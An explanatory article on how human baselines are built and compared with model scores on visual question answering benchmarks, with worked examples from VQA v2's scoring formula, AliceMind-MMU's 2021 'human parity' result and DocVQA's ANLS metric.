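# Human baselines versus model scores on visual question answering benchmarks: what the comparison can and cannot show

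## What a human baseline is and how researchers measure one

Visual question answering (VQA) means answering questions about an image, such as a photograph, a chart or a document page. Researchers test AI models on this task with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images and questions with stored answers. Many also report a human baseline, the score people get on the benchmark, as a reference point for the model scores. This baseline depends partly on whom the researchers asked, what they asked and how they marked the replies, so other reasonable decisions would have produced a different number.

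In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) had online workers look at everyday photographs and write questions that any person could answer but a "smart robot" probably could not, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" Each question and its photograph make one item. Ten other workers answered each question, and their answers are the item's reference answers. A program marks a new answer, from a model or a person, by comparing it with these. A question can have several right answers. For example, "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all fit the same question about a colour.

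Document questions leave less room for correct answers that differ from the reference answer. In *DocVQA*, Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020) paired a scanned letter with the question "Mention the ZIP code written?", for which the reference answer is 80202. The workers who wrote the reference answers had to copy them word for word from the page. Even so, the reference answer to another item is "(910) 741-0673", and a person who leaves out the brackets has read the number correctly but typed something different.

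Developers train their models on some of a benchmark's items, and the organisers reserve others, called the test set, for measuring performance. DocVQA's test set has 5,188 of its 50,000 questions. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their test scores. Agrawal and colleagues based theirs on one part of the test set and kept the results on another part private, so that a gap between a model's two scores would reveal that it had been fitted too closely to the public part. The human baseline often has its own row on a leaderboard. On the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, a collection of text tasks, the human baseline ranked eighth when Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined how the organisers had obtained it (*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, 2023).

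### From a group of people to a number

A human baseline depends on who takes the test, and people score higher when their training fits the questions. Ten graduate students volunteered for *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), which covers visual reasoning in several subjects, and the researchers gave each student questions from their own area of proficiency. A random adult would presumably do worse. The 16 adults who answered all 388 questions of *BabyVision* (2026) each held at least a bachelor's degree. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends a broader, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample would probably score lower than a panel of graduates, but it would be much clearer which population the baseline represents.

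Screening crowdworkers also raises the human score. Declerck and colleagues report that for six of the SuperGLUE tasks, the organisers held a training round and admitted only workers who did at least as well as the median, which excluded roughly the weaker half from the real test.

The choice of items can matter just as much. Having people answer a whole test set is expensive, so researchers often give them a random sample of it. On those six SuperGLUE tasks, people answered 100 items per task, in one case 3% of the test set, while the models answered every item. Random sampling does not systematically favour people or models, but a sample may happen to be easier or harder than the full set. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true scores compatible with the sample result. The range is wider with fewer people or items, and a small gap between a model and the human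 baseline is then weak evidence of a real difference.

In *H-ARC*, LeGris and Vong (2024) show how much the choice of items alone can change a result. They tested 1,729 people on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People averaged 76.2% on the 400 training puzzles and 64.2% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, a twelve-point gap within one study and one puzzle format. Both figures were slightly lower than earlier estimates, which were based on subsets or variants of the puzzles.

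Researchers can also select items that people have already solved, which raises the human baseline. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a successor made of small interactive games, the ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed. Every game is therefore solvable by humans, but a typical person might not solve them all, since a game could be kept even if eight of the ten people failed it.

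Test conditions also affect human scores. The thirty adults in *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, had no time limit and could zoom in, which helped them. They could not use calculators or make scratch drawings, which presumably lowered their scores. The ARC Prize Foundation told its participants to wrap up a game after 20 minutes, stopped them at 30 and gave no task-specific instructions, but it paid $5 for every game solved on top of a fee of at least $115. Pay probably matters. Declerck and colleagues found rates from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour across the SuperGLUE tasks and suspect that the lowest rate helps explain a large human deficit on one reading task. Because they compared different tasks and did not run an experiment on pay, they cannot confirm this. People also get tired, and *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* lists fatigue among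 the differences between people and algorithms that a study has to allow for.

Practice and instructions have a better-documented effect. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over how well language models handle the grammar of nested clauses. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than the models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. Burnell and colleagues therefore want people and models to get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools.

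Collecting the answers also involves choices that affect the human score. StateSight counted blank or invalid answers as wrong, which lowers the score. The ARC Prize Foundation excluded sessions in which participants rushed through the games with little effort, which raises it. Such exclusions reduce the effect of boredom on the baseline, but if they are very strict, the baseline describes only the most diligent participants.

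### One set of answers, several scores

Next the researchers have to combine the answers of several people. Suppose three people answer the same five items (the example is invented):

| Item | Reference answer | Person A | Person B | Person C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices of pizza | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Colour of the awning | green | green | blue | green | green |
| Year on the letter | 1970 | 1970 | 1970 | 1976 | 1970 |
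| Total on the invoice | 482 | 482 | 482 | 428 | 482 |
| Side of the door with the lamp | left | right | left | left | left |
| **Score** | | **80%** | **60%** | **60%** | **100%** |

The mean score is 67%, the best person scores 80%, and the majority vote scores 100%. A model that scores 75% would be above the human baseline if the researchers reported the mean, but below it if they reported the best person's score or the majority vote. The vote is right on every item because no more than one person got any item wrong, and the other two outvoted that person. The vote would be wrong if most people made the same mistake. If Person B had also misread the invoice as 428, for example, the vote would have been wrong on that item.

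Scores vary in the same way within real panels. In *VIEW2SPACE* (2026), five annotators answered multiple-choice questions about scenes photographed from several viewpoints. They averaged 89.88%, with individual scores ranging from 85.00% to 93.57%. *VisualPuzzles* (Song, Ou and colleagues, 2025) recruited 70 college-level volunteers to solve logic puzzles in pictures, and their scores varied much more: 57.5% at the 5th percentile, 75.0% at the median and 89.3% at the 95th. Some of that spread is luck, because each volunteer solved only a random subset of the puzzles. On one puzzle type the 5th percentile is 0%, although guessing among four options gives 25% on average, which suggests that some volunteers saw only a few puzzles of that type.

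Some studies summarize human scores in more unusual ways. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests how people and models learn the rules of small grid worlds. Its human data consist of 20 attempts at each problem, drawn from a pool of 517 online participants. The researchers used the 80th-percentile score on each problem as the measure of human performance because they judged that low scores often reflected low effort, which is a fair concern. However, each participant solved only five problems, so no individual achieved the overall "human" score.

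Burnell and colleagues prefer to report the share of the human sample that a model outperforms, which reflects the full spread of human scores. They are wary of using the highest human score as the baseline because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, has a more modest rule that would suit VQA equally well: developers should briefly justify any human summary figure that is neither the mean nor the same measure they use for the model.

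Scoring is the last step. Under exact match, an answer is correct only if it is identical to a reference answer, which lowers scores when a right answer can be phrased in several ways. Agrawal and colleagues relax this rule slightly by ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles and converting number words to digits before comparing answers. More lenient formulas give partial credit. StateSight applied the same exact-match rules to people and models. Every answer was either one of six labels or a whole number, so phrasing is unlikely to have lowered either group's scores much.

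### Four things the number may stand for

Researchers use the label "human" for results that mean different things. The median in VisualPuzzles represents the typical person, at least among college-level volunteers. StateSight describes its thirty adults as a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), used to check that the tasks make sense to people and not to estimate the ability of a population.

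In other benchmarks, such as the exam-style MMMU, the human baseline represents experts trained in the subject of the question. Graduate students answering questions from their own fields are closer to this standard than to the typical person. An expert baseline is legitimate if it is labelled as one. Without that label, it invites a bias that Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Buckner argues that AI researchers examine the machine's result sceptically but give far less scrutiny to how the human result was selected and scored.

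A human baseline may also measure agreement among annotators. In VQA, the human accuracy of 83.30% on photographs measures how well workers' answers match those of other workers. It reaches 95.77% on yes/no questions but drops to 72.67% on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number. Much of the shortfall may not be error, because if one worker writes "happy" and another writes "joyful", the program counts them as different answers. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2016), which used an early set of image questions called DAQUAR, the human baseline was only 50.20%. The researchers attributed this figure to the level of agreement among people, and went on to collect about five answers per question to study the disagreement.

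Finally, the human score is seldom the highest score the reference answers allow, though readers may take it for that ceiling. Reference answers do limit scores, because a correct answer earns nothing when the reference is wrong, and differences in wording can also lose points. *Analysis on Image Set Visual Question Answering* (2021) gives human scores of 91.88% and 88.80% on two groups of images, and attributes part of the shortfall to answers such as "white and black" where the reference answer was "black and white". Someone who always guessed the most common wording would beat most individual annotators without seeing any better than they do, and a model trained on thousands of reference answers has had a chance to learn those wordings. Song and colleagues call their human results an "upper-bound reference" but add that future models could surpass them, which would be impossible if the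 results were a true ceiling.

### Performance and competence

Even when the people, items, conditions and scoring are all sound, the result is a score, while most readers want to know about an ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines a distinction that cognitive scientists use and the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone prompts it to show that knowledge. A system can know more than its performance shows. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they have the knowledge but lack the motor control to show it. A machine can also reach a good score by a method that has little to do with the ability in question.

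Firestone's remedy is the "species-fair" comparison, an idea from research on animals. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, for instance by passing its images through a model of the retina. They can also put machine limits on people, or give each side a version of the task that suits it. A difference that remains after such adjustments is more likely to be a deep one. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. The image-recognition networks of the time failed at this even after a million training examples, on a problem where people needed six, and neither eyesight nor the choice of answers could explain the gap.

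One of Firestone's other cases is weaker than it first looked. Some networks confidently classify meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the kind of fixed labels the networks used, people picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. This suggested that part of the difference between people and networks came from the answer format. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and ran five experiments of their own. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the choice of images and the design of the experiment, and no agreement for some kinds of image. The distinction between performance and competence still holds, but these results weaken the hope that a fairer test will settle the matter by itself, because its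 designers also have to choose items and conditions.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models of that year 480 simple grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule behind each solution as well as produce the grid. People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73.0% of the grids right. OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% when it received the grids as rows of numbers, and 5.6% when it received them as images and could not run code. Judged by accuracy alone, o3 looks slightly better than people at abstract reasoning or far worse, depending on the input. With numbers as input, the models' rules often relied on accidents of the encoding, such as the numerical order of the colour codes, and captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's rules did. With images, a substantial share of the rules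 captured the intended idea, even though the models often failed to turn them into correct grids. Sorting the rules took human judgement, so these findings are more subjective than an accuracy figure, but they are more direct evidence of the reasoning the puzzles were meant to test.

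## VQA v2: a model scores above the human baseline in 2021

The human accuracy of 83.30% on photographs was measured on the first version of the VQA benchmark. In 2021 a model overtook the human baseline on the second version, VQA v2. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) introduced VQA v2 to correct a flaw in the first version. The workers who wrote the original questions were looking at the photographs, so they tended to ask about things that were there. Anyone who answered "yes" to every question starting with "Do you see a", without reading further or looking at the photograph, would have scored 87% on those questions.

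Goyal and colleagues therefore tried to give each question a second photograph with a different answer. A worker saw 24 photographs that resembled the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but the old answer was wrong. Workers found no such photograph for 22% of the questions, for example because few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow. Ten new workers then answered the question about the second photograph. Their most common answer was still the old one in about 9% of cases, sometimes because the worker who picked the photograph had made a mistake and sometimes because the ten saw it differently.

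The finished benchmark is very large. VQA's website lists 204,721 photographs, 1,105,904 questions and 11,059,040 answers, which is ten answers for every question.

### How VQA accuracy works

The organisers score an answer by counting the annotators who gave the same one:

accuracy = min(number of matching annotators / 3, 1)

Each match is worth a third of a point, up to one point. The scoring program calculates this ten times, leaving out a different annotator each time, and averages the results. An answer therefore scores 1.00 if at least four of the ten annotators gave it, 0.90 if three did, 0.60 if two did and 0.30 if one did.

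Agrawal and colleagues considered software that would also accept near-synonyms, but rejected it because it would often group "left" with "right".

Suppose a question asks for the colour of a coat, and five annotators write "blue", three "navy" and two "dark blue" (the example is invented):

| Answer | Annotators who gave it | Score if a model gives it | Score of an annotator who gave it, against the other nine |
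|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| navy | 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| dark blue | 2 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| **Average over the ten annotators' answers** | | **0.89** | **0.77** |

A model that answers "blue" gets full marks, because at least four of the five "blue" annotators remain whichever one the program leaves out. If the model answers "navy", the program leaves out a matching annotator in three of the ten rounds, and the model gets two thirds of a point in those rounds and a full point in the rest. The annotators score lower because their own answers don't count as matches. A "navy" annotator can match only two others, and a "dark blue" annotator only one. An annotator drawn at random from the ten averages 0.77, while a new person with the same chance of giving each answer, scored like a model, averages 0.89.

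An eleventh worker scored against nine reference answers should average the same over many questions as any of the ten annotators scored against the other nine, so the formula does not put the annotators twelve points behind a newcomer. The figure of 0.89 assumes that the new person's habits match this particular group of ten exactly. Real groups vary, and a newcomer may prefer a word that few or none of the ten used. If half of all workers said "blue", 30% "navy" and 20% "dark blue", and researchers kept drawing fresh groups of ten, both averages would settle at 0.82.

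The advantage comes from always giving the most common wording. With those same workers, a model that always answered "blue" would average 0.96, 14 points above the human average.

### The people behind the human score

The human score for the first version of VQA measures agreement among the annotators. VQA's *Results Format Overview* explains that the scoring program leaves out one annotator at a time when it scores a machine, to be consistent with the "human accuracies". This implies that the organisers scored each annotator against the other nine. For VQA v2, *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, by Sheng, Singh and colleagues, also treats the human score as agreement between humans. That score is 80.78% on one part of the test set and 80.83% on the part that the main leaderboard uses.

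The human score on VQA v2 is about two and a half points lower than on the first version. The biggest drop, from 72.67% to 67.97%, is on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number. One plausible reason is that nearly half of the items in VQA v2 pair a question with a photograph that the question's writer never saw, which may lead to more varied answers.

Human scores differ even more on validation data, which developers use to check their models before the final test. Sheng and colleagues report 84.73% for the questions on one set of photographs, while the Alibaba team discussed below reports 78.69%. This gap could come from using different questions or from treating the annotator's own answer differently.

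In the first version of VQA, people scored 96.43% on questions starting with "Is there", 43.56% on "Where" questions and 21.50% on "Why" questions. The "Why" score is probably so low because people gave sensible reasons in different words, since adults are unlikely to misunderstand four out of five such questions about everyday photographs.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran a test that reduces this problem. For 3,000 questions, they gave three people per question a list of 18 possible answers to choose from. The average score was 88.53%, against 80.62% for free answers to the same questions. The list made almost no difference on yes/no questions (94.40% with it, 94.78% without), but it raised the score on "other" questions from 69.69% to 84.64%. Wording probably accounts for much of that 15-point gain, but perhaps not all of it, because a list can also help people who don't know the answer.

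Seeing the photograph still adds over 40 points to the human score. Agrawal and colleagues had three workers answer each question without the photograph, and their accuracy was 40.81% overall and 21.22% on "other" questions. Workers who saw a one-sentence caption instead of the photograph reached 57.47% on a smaller set of questions.

On the yes/no questions in the same test, people who could not see the photograph scored 67.60%, while a program that always answered "yes" scored 70.81%. The program needed no common sense to do this, because "yes" was the more common answer in the dataset. A model trained on many thousands of these answers can learn many such regularities. One that received only the questions scored 50.39% overall, about ten points more than people who also answered without the photograph.

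### How AliceMind-MMU took the lead

*Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes AliceMind-MMU, Alibaba's system that scored 81.26% against the human 80.83%. The system has three components, and a small network sends each question to one of them. The largest handles ordinary visual questions and consists of 46 models. These differ mainly in whether they represent the photograph as detected objects, a grid, small patches or a combination of these. Each model chooses from a fixed list of 3,129 answers, and a vote based on the models' scores determines the component's answer.

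The team grouped the questions on which the system had little confidence and found that many were about written text or clocks, so it added the other two components. The second component uses OCR (software that turns text in an image into machine-readable text) and picks the answer from the result. The third finds the clock in the photograph and estimates the time to the nearest five minutes. On a separate part of the test set, the visual component alone scored 80.05%. Adding the text component raised the score to 81.00%, and then adding the clock component raised it to 81.27%.

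The leaderboard also gives scores for three types of question:

| Question type | Approximate share of test | AliceMind-MMU | Human | Difference | Effect on overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 41% | 93.55 | 95.48 | −1.93 | −0.80 |
| Number | 11% | 72.01 | 81.29 | −9.28 | −1.01 |
| Other | 48% | 72.67 | 67.97 | +4.70 | +2.24 |
| **All** | **100%** | **81.26** | **80.83** | **+0.43** | **+0.43** |

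(The shares follow from the overall scores and the scores by type. The last column multiplies each difference by the share.)

The model scored below people on yes/no questions and far below them on number questions. Its whole lead comes from "other" questions, on which annotators agree least. The lead also depends on the mix of questions. It would disappear if "other" questions made up 42% of the test instead of 48%, and if all three types counted equally, people would lead by 81.58% to 79.41%. Chance is a smaller concern because the leaderboard score is based on a very large number of questions.

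Five other entries in the team's table had overtaken people on "other" questions before AliceMind-MMU did, while still trailing them overall. One of them, SimVLM, scored 72.23% on "other" questions but only 66.54% on number questions, for an overall score of 80.34%. Most of the further improvement that took AliceMind-MMU past the overall human baseline came from number questions, where its text and clock components helped. It still scored nine points below people on those questions.

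Another reason to be careful with the lead on "other" questions is that the list of 3,129 answers turns the task into something like a very long multiple-choice test. The visual component can't correctly answer a question whose answer isn't on the list, which is a handicap, but it also never loses points for phrasing a common answer in an unusual way. The workers could, because they typed whatever came to mind.

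Second, the developers used the scoring rule in training. The network that sends questions to the three components learned from the VQA accuracy of each component's answers. The workers, however, were told to answer briefly and factually, and were not trying to predict which word nine other people would choose.

Thirdly, the comparison is between an ensemble of 46 models and individual people. The team's best single model scored 77.61%, more than three points below the human baseline. The human score is an average over individual workers, with no vote to filter out unusual answers. In the multiple-choice test on the first version of VQA, a vote among three people scored 91.54%, three points more than their average. Entering an ensemble is legitimate, and its score is the relevant one if users receive its answer, but the human baseline still represents one worker answering once.

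### Where the model was better and where it was worse

Yan and colleagues also compared the system with people by ability. They sampled 1,000 validation questions and sorted them by hand, putting some questions into more than one category:

| Ability | Questions | AliceMind-MMU | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | 767 | 83.60 | 80.04 |
| Relational reasoning | 159 | 71.19 | 70.20 |
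| Object counting | 103 | 77.76 | 81.29 |
| Reading text | 74 | 52.03 | 76.62 |
| Visual recognition | 70 | 68.14 | 59.76 |
| Reading clocks | 7 | 86.00 | 60.66 |
| Other (ambiguous or unanswerable) | 5 | 70.00 | 49.52 |

The clearest result is that the system scored almost 25 points below the human baseline on reading text. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 74 questions. In one example, the OCR software missed the word "cardinals" on a man's shirt, and the system answered with only the "3" beside it. The system was also weak at counting, particularly when there were more than ten objects or when objects partly hid one another.

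Seven questions are too few to support the team's conclusion that the system is better than people at reading clocks, since one question can move the score by 14 points. The one-point lead on relational reasoning could easily be chance as well.

The lead on commonsense knowledge is based on far more questions. But the team's examples of this category include colours and the weather, where people can agree about what they see and still choose different words, such as "cloudy" and "overcast".

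Visual recognition, such as identifying breeds of dog, styles of furniture and makes of motorbike, offers stronger evidence for the model. The system identified one motorbike from a barely visible logo, which the team suspects people overlooked before making their best guess. The workers may well have known less than the model about these subjects. Some annotators also made real errors on the clock questions, confusing the two hands and reading 8:05 as 1:40. Disagreement over wording therefore can't explain the whole human shortfall, and some of the model's lead on "other" questions may reflect better recognition. The scores don't show how much, because VQA accuracy penalises a wrong answer and an unusual right answer in the same way.

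### "Human parity" in the paper and in the press

Yan and colleagues write that their system achieves "similar or even slightly better results than human being does on VQA". This is correct as a description of the overall score. They also break down the score, acknowledge that the system is worse than humans on numbers, and list counting and reading text and images together among its weaknesses. They add that the system works only in a "closed-set scenario" and that machine intelligence still has a long way to go. However, the paper's title and introduction overstate the result by presenting it as human parity on visual question answering itself.

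*Alibaba's algorithm-powered machine outperforms humans in understanding visuals for the first time* (Zhang, 2021) reported the two overall percentages from an Alibaba statement, 81.26% for the model and 80.83% for humans. The breakdown supports a much narrower claim than that headline. On this mix of questions, the system matched the workers' answers slightly more often than a typical worker matched the other workers' answers, and it did worse than the typical worker on the two types of question where the workers agreed most. Readers who see only the overall percentages are likely to think that a group of people took the test and narrowly lost to a machine that now understands pictures better than they do.

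A system can be useful without meeting this standard, because common usage decides what counts as a good answer to many questions. If someone asks for the colour of a coat, "blue" may be the best reply. But choosing the expected word is a different skill from seeing the coat, and the headline was about seeing. Sheng and colleagues found that workers needed only about five attempts to write a question that fooled the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge. People scored 89.01% on the resulting questions, higher than on VQA v2 itself.

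### Higher scores and human disagreement

Scores on VQA v2 kept rising. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2024) reports 84.03% for BEiT-3, the strongest model on the benchmark at the time, which is 3.2 points above the human baseline. A lead this large is harder to attribute to the mix of questions, but the baseline describes individual workers who disagree with one another, so models can score well above it just by predicting the most popular answer more reliably.

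Annotators often disagree about the answer to a question. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) traces this disagreement to ambiguity, subjectivity and difficulty. *Visual Question* (2016) analyzed nearly half a million questions about images and found that people disagreed on about half of them, including some yes/no and counting questions. *An Entropy Clustering Approach for Assessing Visual Question Difficulty* (2020) grouped questions by difficulty and found that annotators gave an average of 1.72 different answers per question in the easiest group and 5.39 in the hardest.

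Lan and colleagues tested BEiT-3 on 3,248 VQA questions that had received at least two different answers. They split the questions into three equal groups by how confident the annotators had said they were in their answers. BEiT-3's accuracy was 92.1% in the most confident group, 84.5% in the middle group and 75.9% in the least confident group. Part of that decline comes from the accuracy formula, which depends on how many annotators' answers match the model's. The least confident group also had the most different answers per question, and when answers are scattered, even the most popular one has fewer matches.

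The researchers then compared the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The distance was 0.436 for BEiT-3 and 0.448 for LXMERT, an older model tested on a somewhat different set of questions. BEiT-3 was 17 points more accurate, but its probabilities were hardly any closer to the human spread. On one question, people had answered "green", "yellow" and "blue", but BEiT-3 put nearly all its probability on "green".

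Lan and colleagues divided the models' raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which can spread the probability more evenly over the answers without changing the model's first choice. When they chose the constant to fit human answers, the distance fell to 0.340 for BEiT-3 and 0.354 for LXMERT. When they chose it to make BEiT-3's confidence match its accuracy, the distance rose to 0.488. Tuning a model for VQA accuracy alone may therefore make it a worse guide to how people would answer.

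For the human side of this comparison, the researchers weighted each different answer by the average confidence of the people who gave it, not by how many people gave it. This is a weakness because one confident dissenter can count as much as eight people who agree, which makes the human answers look more evenly spread than they were. It probably accounts for some of the measured distance. The small difference between the two models is less affected, since the researchers treated both the same way.

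*An Entropy Clustering Approach* offers similar evidence by comparing the answers of nine models with those of the annotators. Among the easier questions, most of them yes/no, all nine models agreed with each other on almost half of those to which annotators had given five different answers. On harder questions, the models often disagreed with each other even when the annotators were unanimous. Whether models agree is therefore a poor indicator of whether a question has one reasonable answer or several.

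In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop treating such disagreement as noise. They took 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks, all of them text tasks, and had 117 people rate the possible answers on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, people agreed with the benchmark's single correct answer only 69.7% of the time. On a task about recognising supportive language, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Many people also reported being confident in a rating near the middle of the scale, which they chose because they thought the truth lay between two answers, not because they were unsure.

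These numbers don't apply directly to VQA, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks such as moral judgement and humour. Their distinction between "human-level" and "human-like" still applies. A human-level system gets as many answers right as people do, while a human-like system also resembles people in its mistakes, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers. AliceMind-MMU and BEiT-3 are human-level in VQA accuracy, but Lan and colleagues' findings suggest that BEiT-3, at least, is not very human-like.

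Whether that is a fault depends on the question. Ying and colleagues want benchmarks for human-like systems to keep the full range of human answers, but they accept that copying human errors can be counterproductive where a task has an objectively correct answer. A system that learns that some people call a coat "navy" has learned something true about how people describe colours. But when people are asked how many cows are in a field, their answers differ largely because some of them miscount.

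## DocVQA: model scores close to the human baseline

People disagree less when answering questions about scanned documents than about photographs, because the answer is usually printed on the page. The pages in DocVQA come from the UCSF Industry Documents Library, an online archive of papers from the tobacco, food, drug, chemical and fossil fuel industries. They include letters, faxes, forms, tables, advertisements and handwritten slips, many of them decades old and badly scanned. Typical questions are about the date of a fax, the author of a letter or the amount an employee claimed for a taxi to the airport.

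Mathew and colleagues collected the questions and answers in three stages. Workers first wrote questions about a page and copied out the answers. Other workers then answered the same questions without seeing the first answers, and could flag a question that made no sense. When the answers didn't match, the researchers reviewed and corrected the item themselves. They wanted to settle disagreements before anyone took the test, whereas VQA v2 builds them into the score. Most DocVQA items therefore have only one or two reference answers.

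For the human baseline, a few volunteers from the researchers' own institution answered all 5,188 test questions, the same set the models answered. They scored 0.981 on ANLS, the formula the leaderboard uses, and 94.36% on exact match. The group was too small to show how much scores vary from person to person, and volunteers from a research institute were probably more careful than the average crowdworker.

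### How ANLS gives partial credit

ANLS stands for average normalized Levenshtein similarity. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The scoring program divides this distance by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1:

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer string

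The comparison ignores capitalization, and a similarity below 0.5 counts as zero. If a question has several reference answers, the program compares the submitted answer with each and keeps the highest similarity. ANLS is the average of these scores over all questions. Many tables multiply it by 100, so 0.981 and 98.1 are the same score.

The partial credit is there for a good reason. As Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*, explain, it keeps small misspellings caused by poor OCR from costing a model the whole point. But the formula treats every character alike. Here is what it does to the reference answer "(910) 741-0673", which has 14 characters (the other answers are invented):

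| Answer | Distance | ANLS | Exact match | Right number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (910) 741-0673 | 0 | 1.00 | correct | yes |
| (910) 741-0678 | 1 | 0.93 | wrong | no |
| 910 741-0673 | 2 | 0.86 | wrong | yes |
| 9107410673 | 4 | 0.71 | wrong | yes |
| The number given is (910) 741-0673 | 20 | 0.00 | wrong | yes |

The only answer in the table that gives a wrong phone number ranks second, above the correct number written without brackets. A full sentence containing the correct number scores zero because the extra words push the similarity below the cut-off.

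Additional reference answers reduce this problem when the annotators thought of them. LandingAI's *DocVQA Challenge*, a gallery of DocVQA items from a company that sells document-reading software, includes an item about a payment with four reference answers, any of which gets full marks. Among them are "3000.00", "3 000.00" and "3 000 00". Many other items in the gallery have only one reference answer, so a person has to guess the expected format.

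### Why the volunteers have two different scores

The volunteers lost 5.64 points on exact match, so about 293 of their answers differed from every reference answer. They lost only 1.89 points on ANLS, equivalent to about 98 answers scoring zero, so those 293 answers scored about 0.67 on average. If the near misses among them scored 0.9 each, there were roughly 220 near misses and 75 zeros.

The exact match score makes the volunteers look worse than they were. Nourbakhsh and colleagues give two examples of the volunteers' answers. One answer was "-16.1%" where the reference was "(16.1%)", which means the same thing in a set of accounts. The other was "about 1,700" where the reference was "1,700". Both count as wrong on exact match. Against these reference answers, the first scores 0.71 on ANLS. The second scores zero because "about" and the space after it are six of the answer's eleven characters,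 which puts the similarity at 0.45, just below the cut-off.

The ANLS score also has the opposite fault of hiding real misreadings. A volunteer who copied one digit of a telephone number wrongly lost almost no credit. The share of questions that the volunteers got right in the ordinary sense is therefore probably higher than 94.36%, but it could be above or below 98.11%. Someone would have to check the 293 answers by hand to find out.

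### From 66.5 to 97.28

The best of the original baselines scored 0.665, or 66.5 on a 100-point scale, more than 31 points below the volunteers. It used BERT, a language model that received only the text extracted by OCR software and selected part of that text as its answer. It therefore had little information about the page's layout and could not correct OCR mistakes.

Model scores rose quickly. The organisers ran a first challenge between March and May 2020 and, according to Mathew (2020), left it open for further entries. The winner of the 2021 edition scored 0.8705 (Tito, Mathew and colleagues, 2021). In January 2025, the top model scored less than two points below the human baseline.

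Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NEXT*, compare the leaderboard's model entries as of January 2026. Their own model, NEXT-8B, scores 97.28. They built it at Meta to work out what someone might want to watch after a given video, and used DocVQA to test how well it picks up small visual details. Qwen3-VL, a general model from Alibaba that is almost thirty times larger, scores 97.25. The leaderboard also has separate scores by type of question:

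| Question type | Human | NEXT-8B | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 98.25 | 98.19 | 98.37 |
| Table or list | 97.80 | 97.09 | 97.85 |
| Layout | 98.45 | 97.68 | 97.55 |
| Running text | 98.39 | 96.63 | 95.50 |
| Handwriting | 97.17 | 95.75 | 96.58 |
| Figure or diagram | 97.56 | 95.03 | 93.37 |
| Photograph or other image | 97.40 | 96.73 | 92.58 |
| **All** | **98.11** | **97.28** | **97.25** |

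Qwen3-VL scores above the human baseline on forms and on tables and lists, but only by 0.12 and 0.05 points, which is about one question in a thousand. On figures and images it trails people by more than four points. This barely lowers its overall score, so these questions must make up a small part of the test. A benchmark with more diagrams and fewer forms would show a much wider gap between Qwen3-VL and people, even if their accuracy on each type of question stayed the same. NEXT-8B has nearly the same overall score, but its gap to the human baseline varies less by question type. It is below the baseline on every type in the table, but never by more than about two and a half points.

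The volunteers' scores hardly vary by question type, from a low of 97.17 on handwriting to a high of 98.45 on layout. This suggests that people found no part of the test especially hard, and that they lost most of their points to occasional mistakes and differences in format.

Liu and colleagues mention that a multi-agent system, in which several models divide up the work, ranked above NEXT-8B on the leaderboard in January 2026. They don't give its score, so it is unclear whether an entry had already passed 98.11. *ORCA* (Lassoued, Souibgui and Kessentini, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that scores 97.2, slightly less than NEXT-8B, so it is presumably not the system that ranked higher. In ORCA, one model plans how to find the answer, and specialist models for tables, handwriting and so on carry out the plan. If the specialists disagree with the planner, further models question the answer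 and, if doubt remains, hold a debate. ORCA scores 1.1 points more than Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it is built on, but a question that goes through every stage takes about ten seconds or more instead of less than one.

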